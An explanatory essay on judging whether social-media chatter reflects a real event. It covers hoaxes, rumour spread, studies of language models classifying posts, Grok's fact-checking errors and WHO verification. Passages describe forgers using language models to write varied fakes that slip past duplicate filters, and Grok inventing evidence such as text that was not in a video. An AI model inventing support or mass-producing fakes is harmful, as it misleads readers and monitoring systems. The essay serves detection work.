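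Vosoughi and colleagues found that a larger share of true rumours than of false ones had more than 1,000 cascades, each consisting of an original post and its reshares. The number of original posts may therefore be a better guide to truth than the total number of posts. But anyone who pastes or retypes a rumour also starts a new cascade, so the number of cascades is only an upper limit on independent sources.

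Shared wording can reveal pasted posts. *Finding polarized communities and tracking information diffusion on Twitter*, a study of tweets about Ireland's abortion referendum, converts each tweet to lower case, removes hashtags and the names of other users, and groups the tweets that are then identical. It orders each group by time and uses the links between users to work out who probably copied whom. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) applies a looser test to posts by AI agents, grouping those that share a phrase of two to five words. For event detection, a two-word match is too weak a sign of copying, since hundreds of independent witnesses might write "felt shaking". A long sentence repeated with the same spelling mistake is much stronger evidence.

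Ten posts with the same photograph provide at most one photographer's evidence, and ten posts with the same link depend on one article. Timing is harder to interpret. Copies usually appear after the original, but simultaneous posts can come from either programs or people who have just felt an earthquake. An account's history can also help. If forty accounts that opened in the same week and normally discuss cryptocurrency all report a fire in Ohio, one person may be running them. *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (2015) describes a similar way to detect stolen accounts, by looking for posts that don't fit the owner's past behaviour.

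### Four events that never happened

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account, which had almost 2 million followers, to falsely report two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. According to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013), the post drew about 4,000 retweets in the 15 minutes before Twitter suspended the account. MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) reports that the Dow Jones index fell about 1%, from 14,697 to 14,554. *Manipulation and abuse on social media* (2015) puts the temporary loss in share values at $136 billion. The AP announced the hack at 1:12, according to Associated Press (2013), and the index quickly recovered.

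A detector would have counted thousands of posts about explosions at the White House within minutes. Discarding retweets would have left a single original, but it came from one of the world's most reliable sources. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014) argues that investors trusted the tweet immediately because of the agency's authority and its verified badge. It also suggests that high-speed trading programs amplified the fall, which is plausible given how quickly prices moved.

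Good evidence against the story was available at the time. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* points out that it never appeared on the AP's own news wire, where an attack on the president would have been the top item. The White House is full of reporters, so a real explosion would have produced many separate first-hand accounts. Hackers had also taken over the accounts of two CBS news programmes that same week, another reason to trust a lone tweet less than usual.

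On 22 May 2023, a picture of black smoke beside a large building spread on Twitter with claims of an explosion near the Pentagon. Experts concluded that the picture was probably AI-generated. In *How verified accounts helped make fake images of a Pentagon explosion*, Saliba (2023) reports that a verified account posted it at around 8:42 a.m., though this may not have been the first post. The analysis firm Cyabra found about 3,785 accounts that mentioned the story. Dozens were verified, but they didn't appear to be coordinating.

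By 2023, anyone could buy a verified badge on Twitter. Michigan Public's *Fake viral images of an explosion at the Pentagon* (2023) reports that a fake Bloomberg News account with a badge shared the picture, as did the real account of the Russian news service RT. According to The Independent's *Fake AI image of Pentagon exploding goes viral on Twitter*, another widely followed account posted it at 10:06, and the American stock market was down 0.26% by 10:10. The market recovered after officials denied the story.

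A detector would have counted thousands of apparently independent accounts, but they all relied on the same picture. Nick Waters of the investigations group Bellingcat noticed that there were no other images, videos or witnesses. Thousands of people work at the Pentagon, so a real explosion on a Monday morning should have produced photographs from many angles. If 95% of such explosions would produce a second picture within 20 minutes, the lack of one after that time has a likelihood ratio of about 0.05, which would cancel evidence for an explosion with a ratio of 20.

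Waters also noticed that the fence merged into the crowd barriers. Hany Farid, an image forensics specialist, pointed out in an AP fact check carried by the Dumas Clarion that the windows didn't match photographs of the real building. Such flaws helped identify fakes in 2023, but image generators have improved since, and the absence of obvious flaws is now weak evidence that a picture is genuine.

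On 4 April 2024, the first day of X's redesigned Explore page, X promoted the false headline "Iran Strikes Tel Aviv with Heavy Missiles" in the sidebar of its main page. Mashable's *Elon Musk's X pushed a fake headline about Iran attacking Israel* (2024), whose reporter saw the page while the story was trending, found that many paying accounts had pasted the same false text about an attack, alongside an unverified video of explosions. X's software apparently identified the burst of posts as a news story, and Grok wrote the headline. The Decoder suggested a less deliberate cause, that Grok had misread speculation about a possible attack.

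A simple count would have shown a sudden rise in posts from verified accounts about a specific attack on a specific city. Grouping identical posts would have left one unsupported claim and one video of unknown origin. A high starting probability was reasonable because Israel had bombed Iran's embassy in Syria that week. Iran did fire missiles and drones at Israel nine days later. But tension also makes hoaxes more common, since people are more likely to believe and share a story they already expect.

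In September 2026, Facebook pages with names like "Life In Indiana" reported mysterious tremors in various American states. Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) found that AI had generated many of these posts. The captions described rattling windows, lightly shaking floors and people stopping mid-conversation to ask whether others had felt it. They followed a template in which only the names of the state and its cities changed. A companion article on storms, Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026), found the same formula in fake severe-weather warnings.

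These posts imitate the eyewitness reports that detectors look for. The USGS filters remove copies, replies and posts with links, so a fake report that is none of these would get through. A program that removes only exact duplicates would count the Indiana and Kentucky versions as separate reports, and one that locates posts by place name would assign them to real cities. One caption included a note that officials had not confirmed a statewide event, which a program might count as a sign of careful reporting.

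Replacing every place name with a blank would show that the posts share a template. The posts also lack details that real reports usually have. The storm warnings omit dates and the storm's path through neighbouring states. An earthquake strong enough to shake all of Indiana would also shake Kentucky, and seismic instruments would record it. A few pages probably couldn't produce a spike by themselves, but worried readers asking one another about the tremors could.

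### Do true and false stories spread differently?

If false stories spread in a distinctive way, a program could recognize them without understanding their content. Vosoughi and colleagues traced about 126,000 cascades of stories that fact-checkers had investigated on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, and false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted. Automated accounts accelerated both about equally, so human behaviour accounted for the difference. The false stories were also more novel, which may be why people shared them.

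A large number of retweets is therefore no sign that a rumour is true, and may be slight evidence against it. Fact-checkers choose which stories to investigate, which could have biased the sample, so Vosoughi and colleagues also had students check 13,240 other cascades. The results were nearly identical. Both samples contained only rumours, however, so neither shows how false rumours compare with ordinary true news that nobody thinks to question.

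The people spreading the false stories had fewer followers and newer accounts, but the differences were too small to help much in judging any one post. The share of verified users differed by only 0.4 percentage points between the two groups. Giving more weight to verified accounts would have helped almost not at all, even before X began selling the badge.

The shape of the spread was also less helpful than it first seemed. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander re-examined the same data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021) and found that nearly all the differences in shape disappeared when they compared true and false cascades of equal size. Stanford University's *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021) explains that if a true story and a false one had each reached 100 people, nobody could tell them apart from the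 pattern of retweets. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) examined individual retweets and found differences even after allowing for size. For example, the advantage of false rumours shrank as a cascade aged. But an average across many cascades is little help in judging one story that is ten minutes old.

Newer data also show false stories spreading quickly. In *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023), which covers Chile's 2019 protests and the COVID-19 pandemic, true content took six hours to reach the size that false content reached in two, though some of the study's other comparisons could be due to chance. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) found that AI-made misinformation on X was more likely to go viral than other misinformation, even though people found it less believable. The study identified AI-made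 posts from the corrections users had attached to them, so it left out any fakes that nobody had recognized as AI-made, which may well have been the most convincing ones.

False posts can be a small minority during a real disaster. *Beyond Truth Discovery* (Yao, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) used collections of Reddit posts, some of which were labelled as false information. These made up 694 of 12,301 posts about two hurricanes (5.6%) and 471 of 9,456 about the 2025 California wildfires (5.0%). One of the false claims, that emergency aid was a loan, wasn't about whether a disaster had happened. Both collections also began with disasters that had happened, so the figures don't show how often such chatter rises when there is no disaster, and they don't mean that a spike in hurricane posts has a 95% chance of reflecting a hurricane.

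### Denials and questions

Replies might help where retweets don't, because people can object to a story they know is wrong. Researchers usually sort replies into support, denial, questions and other comments, as *A Survey on Stance Detection for Mis- and Disinformation Identification* (2021) describes. In *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2016) sorted replies this way in 330 Twitter conversations about nine news stories, including the Charlie Hebdo shooting and the Germanwings crash. The rumours proved true in 159 of the conversations and false in 68, and remained unverified in 103.

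Before the truth was known, people tended to support true and false rumours alike. The median support score was 0.156 for true rumours and 0.067 for false ones, a small difference but probably not due to chance. The score's exact meaning is unclear because Zubiaga and colleagues define it as a share, which can't be negative, yet report a negative median for false rumours after the debunking. They also combined questions with denials, so the result doesn't show whether questions alone would have been more useful.

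Denials of a false rumour outnumbered support only after somebody had debunked it, when a system would no longer need them. Zubiaga and colleagues review earlier research in which the balance varied greatly between events. Tweets supporting and debunking false rumours were equally common after Chile's 2010 earthquake. After the Boston Marathon bombing, supporting tweets outnumbered debunking tweets by 44 to 1, 18 to 1 and 5 to 1 for three false rumours. A lack of denials is therefore weak evidence that a story is true. Support from established accounts didn't show that a rumour was true either, since the users with the most followers relative to the number of accounts they followed, mostly news organizations, tended to support rumours whether or not they proved true.

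The time a rumour took to resolve was more informative. The median true rumour took about two hours and the median false one more than 14. If a dramatic story still has no confirmation after half a day, a system should lower its estimate that the story is true. This doesn't help in the first few minutes, when retweets of unverified stories peak.

Sceptical questions may be more useful for finding doubtful stories than for judging whether they are true. Resnick (2014) describes a detector that searches Twitter for expressions of scepticism such as "Is this true?" When three tweets with similar text express doubt, it lists the claim as a candidate rumour. An AI system could use the same expressions to decide which claims to investigate first.

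### When systems count one another's mistakes

Reactions to a published story, like the fans' sarcastic confirmations of the Thompson item, can outnumber the posts that led to it. Suppose an AI system publishes a false claim taken from 100 posts, and each post leads on average to r further posts that add no evidence for the event. If r is less than 1, the eventual total is 100 ÷ (1 − r), which is 200 posts when r = 0.5 and 1,000 when r = 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the chatter keeps growing until people lose interest.

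Trading programs have already produced a loop like this. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) describes how automated accounts promoted shares in Cynk, an obscure technology company. It quotes Forbes on how fake news from such accounts can make one trading program buy, and how other programs then treat the purchase as a signal. Cynk was worthless, but its market value reached $6 billion before the regulator suspended trading. The accounts were so crude that their operators were probably trying to fool programs, not people. *The Rise of Social Bots* (2014) warns that automated traders can't check facts, and reports that investors had already lost money by the time analysts recognized this kind of scheme.

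AI summaries make the loop harder to detect. Suppose one system turns 50 pasted posts into a headline, and a second rewrites the headline as a short article. A third system finds both and counts them as two sources. The posts' identical wording was evidence that they came from one place, but each rewrite removes more of that evidence. If the first system then reads the third's report, it may conclude that its headline was correct.

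A system can reduce the problem by recording the original posts behind each claim and counting only those. It can also ignore posts that react to its own announcements. This works only if other systems identify their sources, and many summaries don't. Human corrections can also slow the spread. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* found that posts on X drew much less engagement once they carried a corrective note from other users. But an automated system may act before a note appears.

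### Defences and the forgers who know them

Removing duplicates would have exposed the pasted Iran story. A forger who knows about this defence can ask a language model for 500 versions, each with its own wording, spelling mistakes and supposed location. Looser matching might catch some of them, but it would also remove more posts from real witnesses. If 200 people in one town all write "earthquake!", strictly removing duplicates leaves one report. When the system can't tell whether similar posts are independent, it can give each extra post a small weight.

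Giving more weight to reliable sources would have reduced the influence of many accounts in the Pentagon case, but it would have made the AP hack more convincing. Forgers can steal a trusted account, buy an old one or pay for a badge. Software may detect a stolen account from a change in behaviour, but a careful thief can imitate the owner's style. It is harder to fool a system that also checks a second channel controlled by the same organization. To pass that check in 2013, the hackers would have had to break into the AP's news wire too.

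A second channel helps confirm an event only if whoever faked the chatter can't fake that channel too. On 11 September 2014, people in St. Mary Parish, Louisiana, received text messages about an explosion at a local chemical plant while the same story spread on social media. There was no explosion. A system that treated the texts and the posts as independent would have been misled, but a call to the plant would have settled the question.

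Requiring first-hand detail would exclude news reactions and simple copies. But the AI-made earthquake posts already mention rattling windows and startled conversations, and a language model can easily add a street name or a frightened dog. The requirement would also exclude many genuine reports, because people who have just felt an earthquake tend to write very little. Details are more useful if someone can check them, such as an exact time, a view that should appear on a nearby traffic camera, or damage to a building that other people can see. A forger can invent these too, but each one gives checkers another chance to discover that the report is false.

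Keeping the rules secret gives limited protection. A forger can publish small hoaxes, watch which ones trigger an announcement and adjust the next one. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding honest mistakes, as it did with Google's search terms.

The frequency of convincing fakes limits what a system can learn from posts, however well it filters them. If the base rate of an event is p and the chance of a fake that passes every filter is f, the odds that the event happened can't be much better than p to f after such chatter. Suppose an attack at the White House injures a president once in 50 years, and hackers plant a story like that on a major news account once in five. Real attacks would then account for about 9% of such reports. The second figure is a guess, but hackers planted such stories twice in less than two years, first a false assassination report on Fox News's politics account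 in July 2011 and then a story on the AP's account. Another 4,000 retweets would not change the probability, but a matching story on the AP's wire would raise it sharply.

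## What do language models add, and where do they fail?

A program that counts the word "earthquake" treats "that was not an earthquake" as a report of one, as the USGS detector did after a space shuttle's sonic boom. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can usually distinguish a denial from a report. Suppose 40 matching tweets arrive in a minute, after an hour that averaged one a minute, and 30 of them deny an earthquake. The USGS rule required more than 14 tweets, so the plain count sets off an alert. If a language model first removes the 30 denials, ten remain and no alert goes out.

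Language models also make it easier to separate first-hand reports from comment. Lamb and colleagues' classifiers could do this only for flu, but a language model can attempt it for any event, given a written instruction. It can translate posts and group those about the same event even if they have no words in common. Grouping would help with hoaxes reworded to get past a duplicate filter, but a model may also merge reports of two separate fires in the same city on the same evening.

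Language models may help most with events too small to cause a spike. If a nursery closes because half its children have an eye infection, perhaps only one parent will post about it. A model that reads every post could find that report, which a detector that counts posts would miss.

### Reading posts about pink eye

Deiner, Deiner and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Large Language Models to Classify Epidemiological Characteristics*, tested this idea on conjunctivitis (pink eye). They gave seven models one post at a time and asked how certain each model was, from 0 to 100%, that the post was about a current outbreak involving more than one person. They told the models to give zero to posts about dreams, rumours and films, and higher scores to posts with phrases such as "school closed".

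The first test used 1,152 synthetic posts. An ordinary program had assembled them from stock phrases, so each came with a preassigned probability of an outbreak. The answers of GPT-4 and another model, Mixtral 8x22b, had correlations of 0.73 and 0.77 with these probabilities. But answers can correlate well and still be too high or too low, as happened with Google Flu Trends. GPT-4 had a calibration error of 16.6 percentage points, and its answers were too spread out. When its answer rose by 50 points, the preassigned probability rose by only about 32 on average.

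Deiner and colleagues also used 370 real posts from X, 290 from web forums and 956 from YouTube. Two people who knew social media well but had no medical training rated 72 posts, a third of them synthetic and the rest from X and forums. The raters' agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.76 with each other and 0.63 with GPT-4. With so few posts, the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.65 to 0.84 between the raters and 0.47 to 0.75 with GPT-4), so GPT-4 may have been almost as good as another human rater or clearly worse.

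GPT-4 had much more trouble identifying the cause of the illness. Its average sensitivity, measured against the judgements of two eye specialists, was 63% on synthetic posts, 47% on forum posts and 10% on posts from X. Posts on X are short and rarely contain the clues a doctor would want. Testing the model only on synthetic posts would have greatly overstated its performance on real ones.

GPT-4 gave 0% to a post about a dream and 10% to a post that its writer had marked as a joke. It gave 90% to a forum post by somebody who had only seen news of outbreaks in India, Pakistan and Vietnam. That was a fair answer to the question, since the post was about an outbreak. But such a post contaminates the data for event detection, because its writer knew only what the news had reported. The instructions should have asked separately whether the writer had seen any cases. GPT-4 also gave 100% to a post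 about three infected members of one family, which a health agency probably wouldn't call an outbreak.

The study shows that a model can read posts much as people do, but it doesn't show how many of the outbreaks were real, because Deiner and colleagues compared the models' answers with human ratings instead of medical records. Their search had already excluded posts about animals, artworks and celebrities with pink eye, so the data contained less irrelevant chatter than a live system would receive. The models often agreed with one another; on forum posts, Claude 3 Sonnet's answers had a correlation of 0.93 with GPT-4's. But models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Deiner and colleagues suggest using models as a first screen that alerts health agencies to small or severe outbreaks, which people would then investigate.

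### AI in WHO's monitoring system

WHO has begun to add such functions to its open-source monitoring system, EIOS. The system's newsletter, EIOS (2025), reports that version 2.0 combines AI with new data sources and a multilingual interface, and that users received it at the end of September 2025, ahead of the official launch on 13 October. According to Health Tech World's *WHO upgrades public health intelligence system* (2025), the AI functions include automated analysis and signal detection, and the system can transcribe and translate radio broadcasts. In places where few people are online, radio could reveal outbreaks that a system limited to posts and web articles would miss.

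WHO's *Collaboration*, a page written before the launch, describes several more projects. One would summarize clusters of related articles, and another would use language models to help detect unusual events. A third would search by meaning instead of relying on lists of words and rules, as the existing system did. WHO was also working with the Robert Koch Institute on a relevance score, based on examples that analysts had labelled, to place irrelevant items at the bottom of the page. Version 2.0 may not have included all of this at launch, because WHO planned to release its advanced AI analysis in later versions.

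None of these descriptions gives an error rate. An error rate matters most for the relevance score, because a program that learns from analysts' past choices can also learn their oversights. If analysts have always skipped a certain kind of report, the program will rank it low, and they will be even less likely to discover that it mattered. WHO could check for this by having analysts read a random sample of the low-scoring items.

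### Three kinds of error

A system that uses a language model to make event claims can go wrong in three ways:

1. **Misreading:** It gets wrong what a post states or what a picture shows, as when Grok took the jokes about Klay Thompson's "bricks" literally.
2. **Trusting a poor source:** It reads a claim correctly but believes it without good reason, which is one explanation for the false headline about Iranian missiles hitting Tel Aviv.
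3. **Inventing support:** It adds evidence that no source contains, such as the statement in the Thompson item that nobody was hurt.

These errors need different remedies. A better model may stop misreading slang, but even one that understood every post would still repeat a well-written lie. Checking the source would expose the lie, but a detail the system made up has no source to check, so somebody has to compare the system's statement with the posts it supposedly came from.

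### 312 answers about one video

All three errors occurred in June 2025, when Israel and Iran were at war and X users asked Grok whether posts about the fighting were true. According to *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a policy group, collected about 450,000 Grok posts from 12 to 15 June. Another language model, GPT-4.1, classified nearly 130,000 of them as concerning the conflict. Almost half of those dealt with misinformation and verification.

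DFRLab used the 130,000 posts to find out what Grok was writing about, and did not check them all for accuracy. Its error rate comes from one AI-generated video, viewed over 6.8 million times, that supposedly showed Ben Gurion Airport near Tel Aviv in ruins. Users asked Grok about the video 353 times, and it answered 312 times. Sometimes it both confirmed and denied the destruction within the same minute. Before X displayed a community note (a correction written by users), 31% of the answers confirmed that the video showed damage at Ben Gurion. Including answers that placed the damage at another airport raises this to 34%.

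With a 31% rate of false confirmations, somebody who asked three times had about a 67% chance of getting at least one, if the answers were independent. A person who wanted the video to be real could keep asking and then share the answer they liked. A monitoring system could instead ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement as a warning. Taking the majority of three answers would have reduced the rate of false confirmations only from 31% to 23%, and it would increase the error rate for any video that the model usually gets wrong.

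Some answers included invented evidence. Grok reported that the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" appeared in the video, but the only text in it was "Tel Aviv", in Arabic. Other answers attributed the damage to a real missile attack on Ben Gurion Airport on 4 May. Grok made a similar mistake with an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings, citing accurate reports from CBS News, CNN and *Newsweek*. Although those reports were good evidence that missiles were hitting Israel, they did little to show that the video was genuine, because a real attack prompts people to post fakes as well as real footage.

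The community note appeared by 2:39 p.m., and Grok began citing it a minute later. Grok cited the note 67 times when rejecting the video, although a few answers still called the video real. So most of the improvement came from people who had already checked the video. A system usually has no such note in the first minutes after an event.

Grok was consistent in at least one case. A post claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel, a story the same user had posted before as an April Fool's joke. In more than 170 answers that DFRLab examined, Grok replied that it could not verify the claim. It may have done better here because the claim had no video to misinterpret, but one rumour is not enough to be sure.

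NPR's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025) describes a small check of other chatbots. ChatGPT and Gemini correctly said that one image was not from the Iran-Israel war, but attributed it to the wrong military operations. Claude said it couldn't authenticate the material. That was less helpful than a correct identification, but a system that passed this answer on would not have made a false claim about an event.

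### Real events that Grok placed elsewhere

The airport video could have led a system to report an event that never happened. In 2026, Grok made the opposite mistake by attributing images of a real event to other places. On 28 February, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, a strike hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. *Grok Amplifies Misinformation*, by Factnameh, a fact-checking organization that covers Iran, reports that when users asked about videos of the strike, Grok said they showed a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. It identified photographs of the victims' freshly dug graves as pictures from Jakarta, Indonesia, and gave other users a different explanation.

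A system that relied on these answers could have missed a real attack on a school. Suppose it gave the attack a 10% probability before seeing the videos, and genuine footage has a likelihood ratio of 20. Genuine videos should then raise the probability to 69%. If the system misidentifies the footage as coming from Peshawar, the probability stays at 10%. If it also treats recycled footage as a sign of a hoax, with a likelihood ratio of 0.5, the probability falls to about 5%. More genuine videos wouldn't help if the system misidentified them in the same way.

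People share old footage as new in every war, so "this is from an earlier attack" is often a good guess. But a model can easily get this wrong, because its training data can contain the Peshawar attack but not one that happened this morning. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Factnameh that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the words of the question. He recommends asking it only to describe what is visible or to read any text, because asking "Is this real?" leads it to guess at things the image doesn't show.

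Grok needed better evidence about where and when each video was filmed, rather than more scepticism. In the same war, it accepted an AI-generated video of missiles falling on Israel as real and identified old footage of an Israeli strike in Gaza as recent footage from Tehran. More scepticism might have prevented those errors, but it would have made the Minab error more likely.

Other systems have also rejected genuine images. In June 2025, California's governor posted a photograph of National Guard troops sleeping on a floor in Los Angeles. NPR reports that when users submitted it to ChatGPT, the chatbot identified it as fake, until a team led by the image forensics specialist Hany Farid authenticated it. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Grok had described a genuine police video of a London rally as footage from 2020. These individual cases don't show how often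 such errors occur, but they show that the problem isn't limited to one war or one chatbot.

The language of the question can also change the answer. When users asked Grok about the missile video in English, it confirmed an Iranian strike and supplied a date, but in Arabic it connected the video with Gaza. Both answers were wrong. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* tested six chatbots on current news from six regional BBC services. Only one of the services publishes in English, yet nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, and the chatbots performed worse in Hindi. Translation is of little use if a system doesn't look at local sources. The first reports of a factory fire in Uttar Pradesh will probably be in Hindi, and there may be no English ones for hours.

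### Sources that look rigorous

Reading a source correctly leaves the question of how much weight to give it. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on invented workplace conversations in which four sources disagreed about a number. In one of the three scenarios, a county health department wanted to know how many residents had an infection. The sources were a senior health officer, the state's surveillance network, school nurses and an epidemiologist on the staff. Pradhan and Goley varied how the epidemiologist presented the estimate and measured its influence on the model's answer:

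influence = (model's answer − average of the other sources) ÷ (epidemiologist's estimate − average of the other sources)

Suppose the epidemiologist estimates 2.0% and the other three estimate 8.0%, 8.5% and 9.0%, which average 8.5%. The epidemiologist's influence is 0 if the model answers 8.5%, 0.5 if it answers 5.25%, and 1 if it answers 2.0%.

When the source disagreed with the other three, adding a sensible method and valid statistics to its bare estimate raised its influence by 0.445 on average across the scenarios. In the example, that would move the answer by about 2.9 percentage points. This is reasonable, since an estimate backed by a good method deserves more weight. The models also gave little weight to technical jargon that didn't suit the task.

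The models did much worse at noticing bad numbers. Some versions of the public health conversation changed only a correlation, from 0.71 to 0.97, which is higher than such noisy data could plausibly produce. Across all three scenarios, impossible or implausible statistics should have added no influence, but they added about 74% as much as valid ones. When asked which source in the public health conversation was most credible, the models chose the one with the implausible correlation in 89% to 100% of trials.

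When asked to review the claim by itself for statistical problems, five of the six models identified the implausible correlation in 75% to 97% of reviews, while GPT-5.4 did so in 20%. In the full conversation, the five models whose reasoning Pradhan and Goley could read questioned the figure in about 1% to 6% of trials, and even then they usually went on to endorse the source. The full conversation included more sources, but it also asked for an estimate instead of a review, so some of the drop may have occurred because nobody had asked the models to check the claim.

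Pradhan and Goley tried adding such a request. One instruction told the model to verify that each source's statistics were consistent, and another gave it a checklist naming the kinds of flaw in the experiment. These are the resulting influence scores for three of the models:

| Model | Instruction | Flawed statistics | Valid statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | None | 0.67 | 0.68 |
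| | Verify statistics | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| | Checklist | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| | Verify statistics | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| | Checklist | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | None | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| | Verify statistics | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| | Checklist | 0.36 | 0.48 |

The paper concludes that the instructions made models more sceptical in general without making them better at telling valid statistics from flawed ones, because models that gave less weight to flawed statistics also gave less to valid ones. That seems too harsh. With the checklist, the gap between the weight given to valid and flawed statistics widened in all six models, and just asking Opus 4.5 to verify the figures was enough to open a clear gap. The checklist is unrealistic, though, since a real system would rarely know in advance which flaws to look for.

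Disclosing a conflict of interest had almost no effect. It changed a source's influence by 0.018 on average, or about 0.1 percentage points in the example, and by 0.056 when the source stood alone. The effect of a real conflict could be larger, because some of the disclosures were hardly conflicts. In the public health scenario, one was that the epidemiologist had presented the same model at a conference. Another was that this model had predicted the spring surge two weeks before state surveillance caught it, which is a reason to trust the epidemiologist more. Other scenarios had clearer conflicts, such as an analyst who had originally brought the company under review to the investors.

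The experiment also doesn't show whether the models made any allowance for second-hand information. The surveillance network's and school nurses' figures always reached the models through a colleague, who could have misquoted them. Pradhan and Goley never compared this with a version in which those sources gave their figures directly.

All of this concerns four sources and a numerical estimate, which is quite different from thousands of posts about a possible explosion. Still, the main weakness, giving extra weight to precise detail, would be easy to exploit. Someone faking an earthquake report could add a magnitude of 4.73, a margin of error of 0.01 and a sentence about the number of seismic stations. A system should check whether such figures are possible before giving them extra weight.

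### Which errors have shrunk?

Chatbots have become better at rejecting false stories, though progress has been uneven. In August 2025, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found that leading chatbots gave wrong answers 35% of the time when asked about false claims in the news. They answered every question, whereas a year earlier they had sometimes declined. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed four assistants' answers about the news. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* reports that 45% of answers were wrong, but that serious errors had fallen from 51% to 37% since an earlier BBC test.

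A more recent test had better results. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots. NPR and NewsGuard wrote the 30 questions about stories that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. By publication in late August, even the newest story was about a month old, so the chatbots could often have found a published correction. The test therefore doesn't show how the chatbots would have handled these stories in the first hour after they appeared.

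Full Fact came closer to testing that by asking chatbots about fake content and false claims before and after it published its own articles on them. It found 39 major errors in five months, some of which the chatbots corrected days later. This is a count, not a rate, so it can't be compared with NewsGuard's 35%. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a separate test in which Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Most answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive political questions. But some chatbots presented outdated information as current or changed their answers from one day to the next.

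Misreading has probably declined most for written posts, since even GPT-4, now an old model, recognized dreams and marked jokes. The Minab case suggests that images and video remained a serious problem in early 2026. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during the war Grok sometimes missed manipulated material and sometimes answered accurately and cited professional fact-checkers. There is less evidence about invented support, because a test that scores whole answers doesn't show whether a wrong detail came from a bad source or no source. Models' tendency to give too much weight to impressive statistics may also have changed, since newer models have replaced those that Pradhan and Goley tested.

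Tests that use only false stories also can't detect the Minab kind of error. A chatbot that answered "that's false" to every question would get a perfect score on NPR's 30 questions, but it would also deny every real attack, earthquake and outbreak. A better test would include true events that seemed just as doubtful when the first posts appeared, and report errors on true and false stories separately.

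## What turns a signal into a confirmed event?

A chatbot that answers questions about breaking news usually has little evidence beyond other people's posts and articles, while health agencies can also ask someone in a position to know. Their procedure is slow and relies on governments that may not want to answer, but it is unusually well documented.

### From filtering to publication

WHO and its regional offices handle a signal in roughly five steps:

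1. Software and staff filter incoming articles, posts and official reports to remove duplicates and irrelevant items.
2. Analysts judge whether what remains could matter to public health. South Korea's agency, for instance, looks for unusual events and clusters of illness or death.
3. WHO asks the country concerned whether the report is true.
4. Specialists assess how much harm the event could do and how far it could spread.
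5. WHO informs other governments, and sometimes the public.

The rules for contacting the country come from a treaty, WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)*. It defines verification as a government's confirmation of the status of an event in its own territory. A hospital or foreign laboratory can therefore correctly report an outbreak that remains unverified under the treaty. WHO may use unofficial reports, but it must try to get verification before acting on them. Because it only has to try, a government can't block WHO by ignoring the request.

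The government has 24 hours to reply or acknowledge the request, and to pass on whatever information it has. The treaty sets no deadline for finding out the truth, which may depend on a distant laboratory. If the government declines WHO's help and the risk is serious enough, WHO "should" tell other countries what it knows. The wording was "may" until the current version took effect on 19 September 2025, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025).

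The treaty is stricter about information that a government has reported to WHO. After sharing this information with other governments, WHO may publish it only if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative account. Public chatter can therefore speed up official publication even when it doesn't prove that the event happened.

The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's office for the Americas, reports in *Epidemic Intelligence* that it screens over 2 million pieces of information a year. In 2024, it detected 1,418 potential signals and recorded 150 events, of which 92 were substantiated. The PPV is 61% for recorded events and about 6.5% for potential signals. The second figure is rough because PAHO, like WHO, also learns of some events directly from governments.

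PAHO doesn't explain what happened to the other 58 events. Its staff can discard an event, keep monitoring it, offer the country help, publish information or, very rarely, escalate it to an international emergency. They discard events that pose no international risk at the time, so a discarded event may be real. The 58 could include false reports, small outbreaks and questions that nobody answered. PAHO can also confirm an event without knowing what it was. Of the 92 substantiated events, 82 were infectious diseases, and PAHO lists one as "undetermined".

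### When a government denies an outbreak

On 10 September 2019, WHO learned from unofficial reports that a person with suspected Ebola had died in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania. It immediately asked for verification, according to the statement reproduced in Global & Disaster Medicine's *The WHO is getting nervous about Ebola in Tanzania* (2019). The next day it heard unofficially that a laboratory test was positive. WHO AFRO's *Tanzanian authorities inform WHO they have no cases of Ebola* (2019) reports that on 14 September the government formally denied having any cases, but did not say what else might have caused the illnesses. PBS's *UN agency* reports that WHO then complained publicly that the lack of information made it hard to assess the risk.

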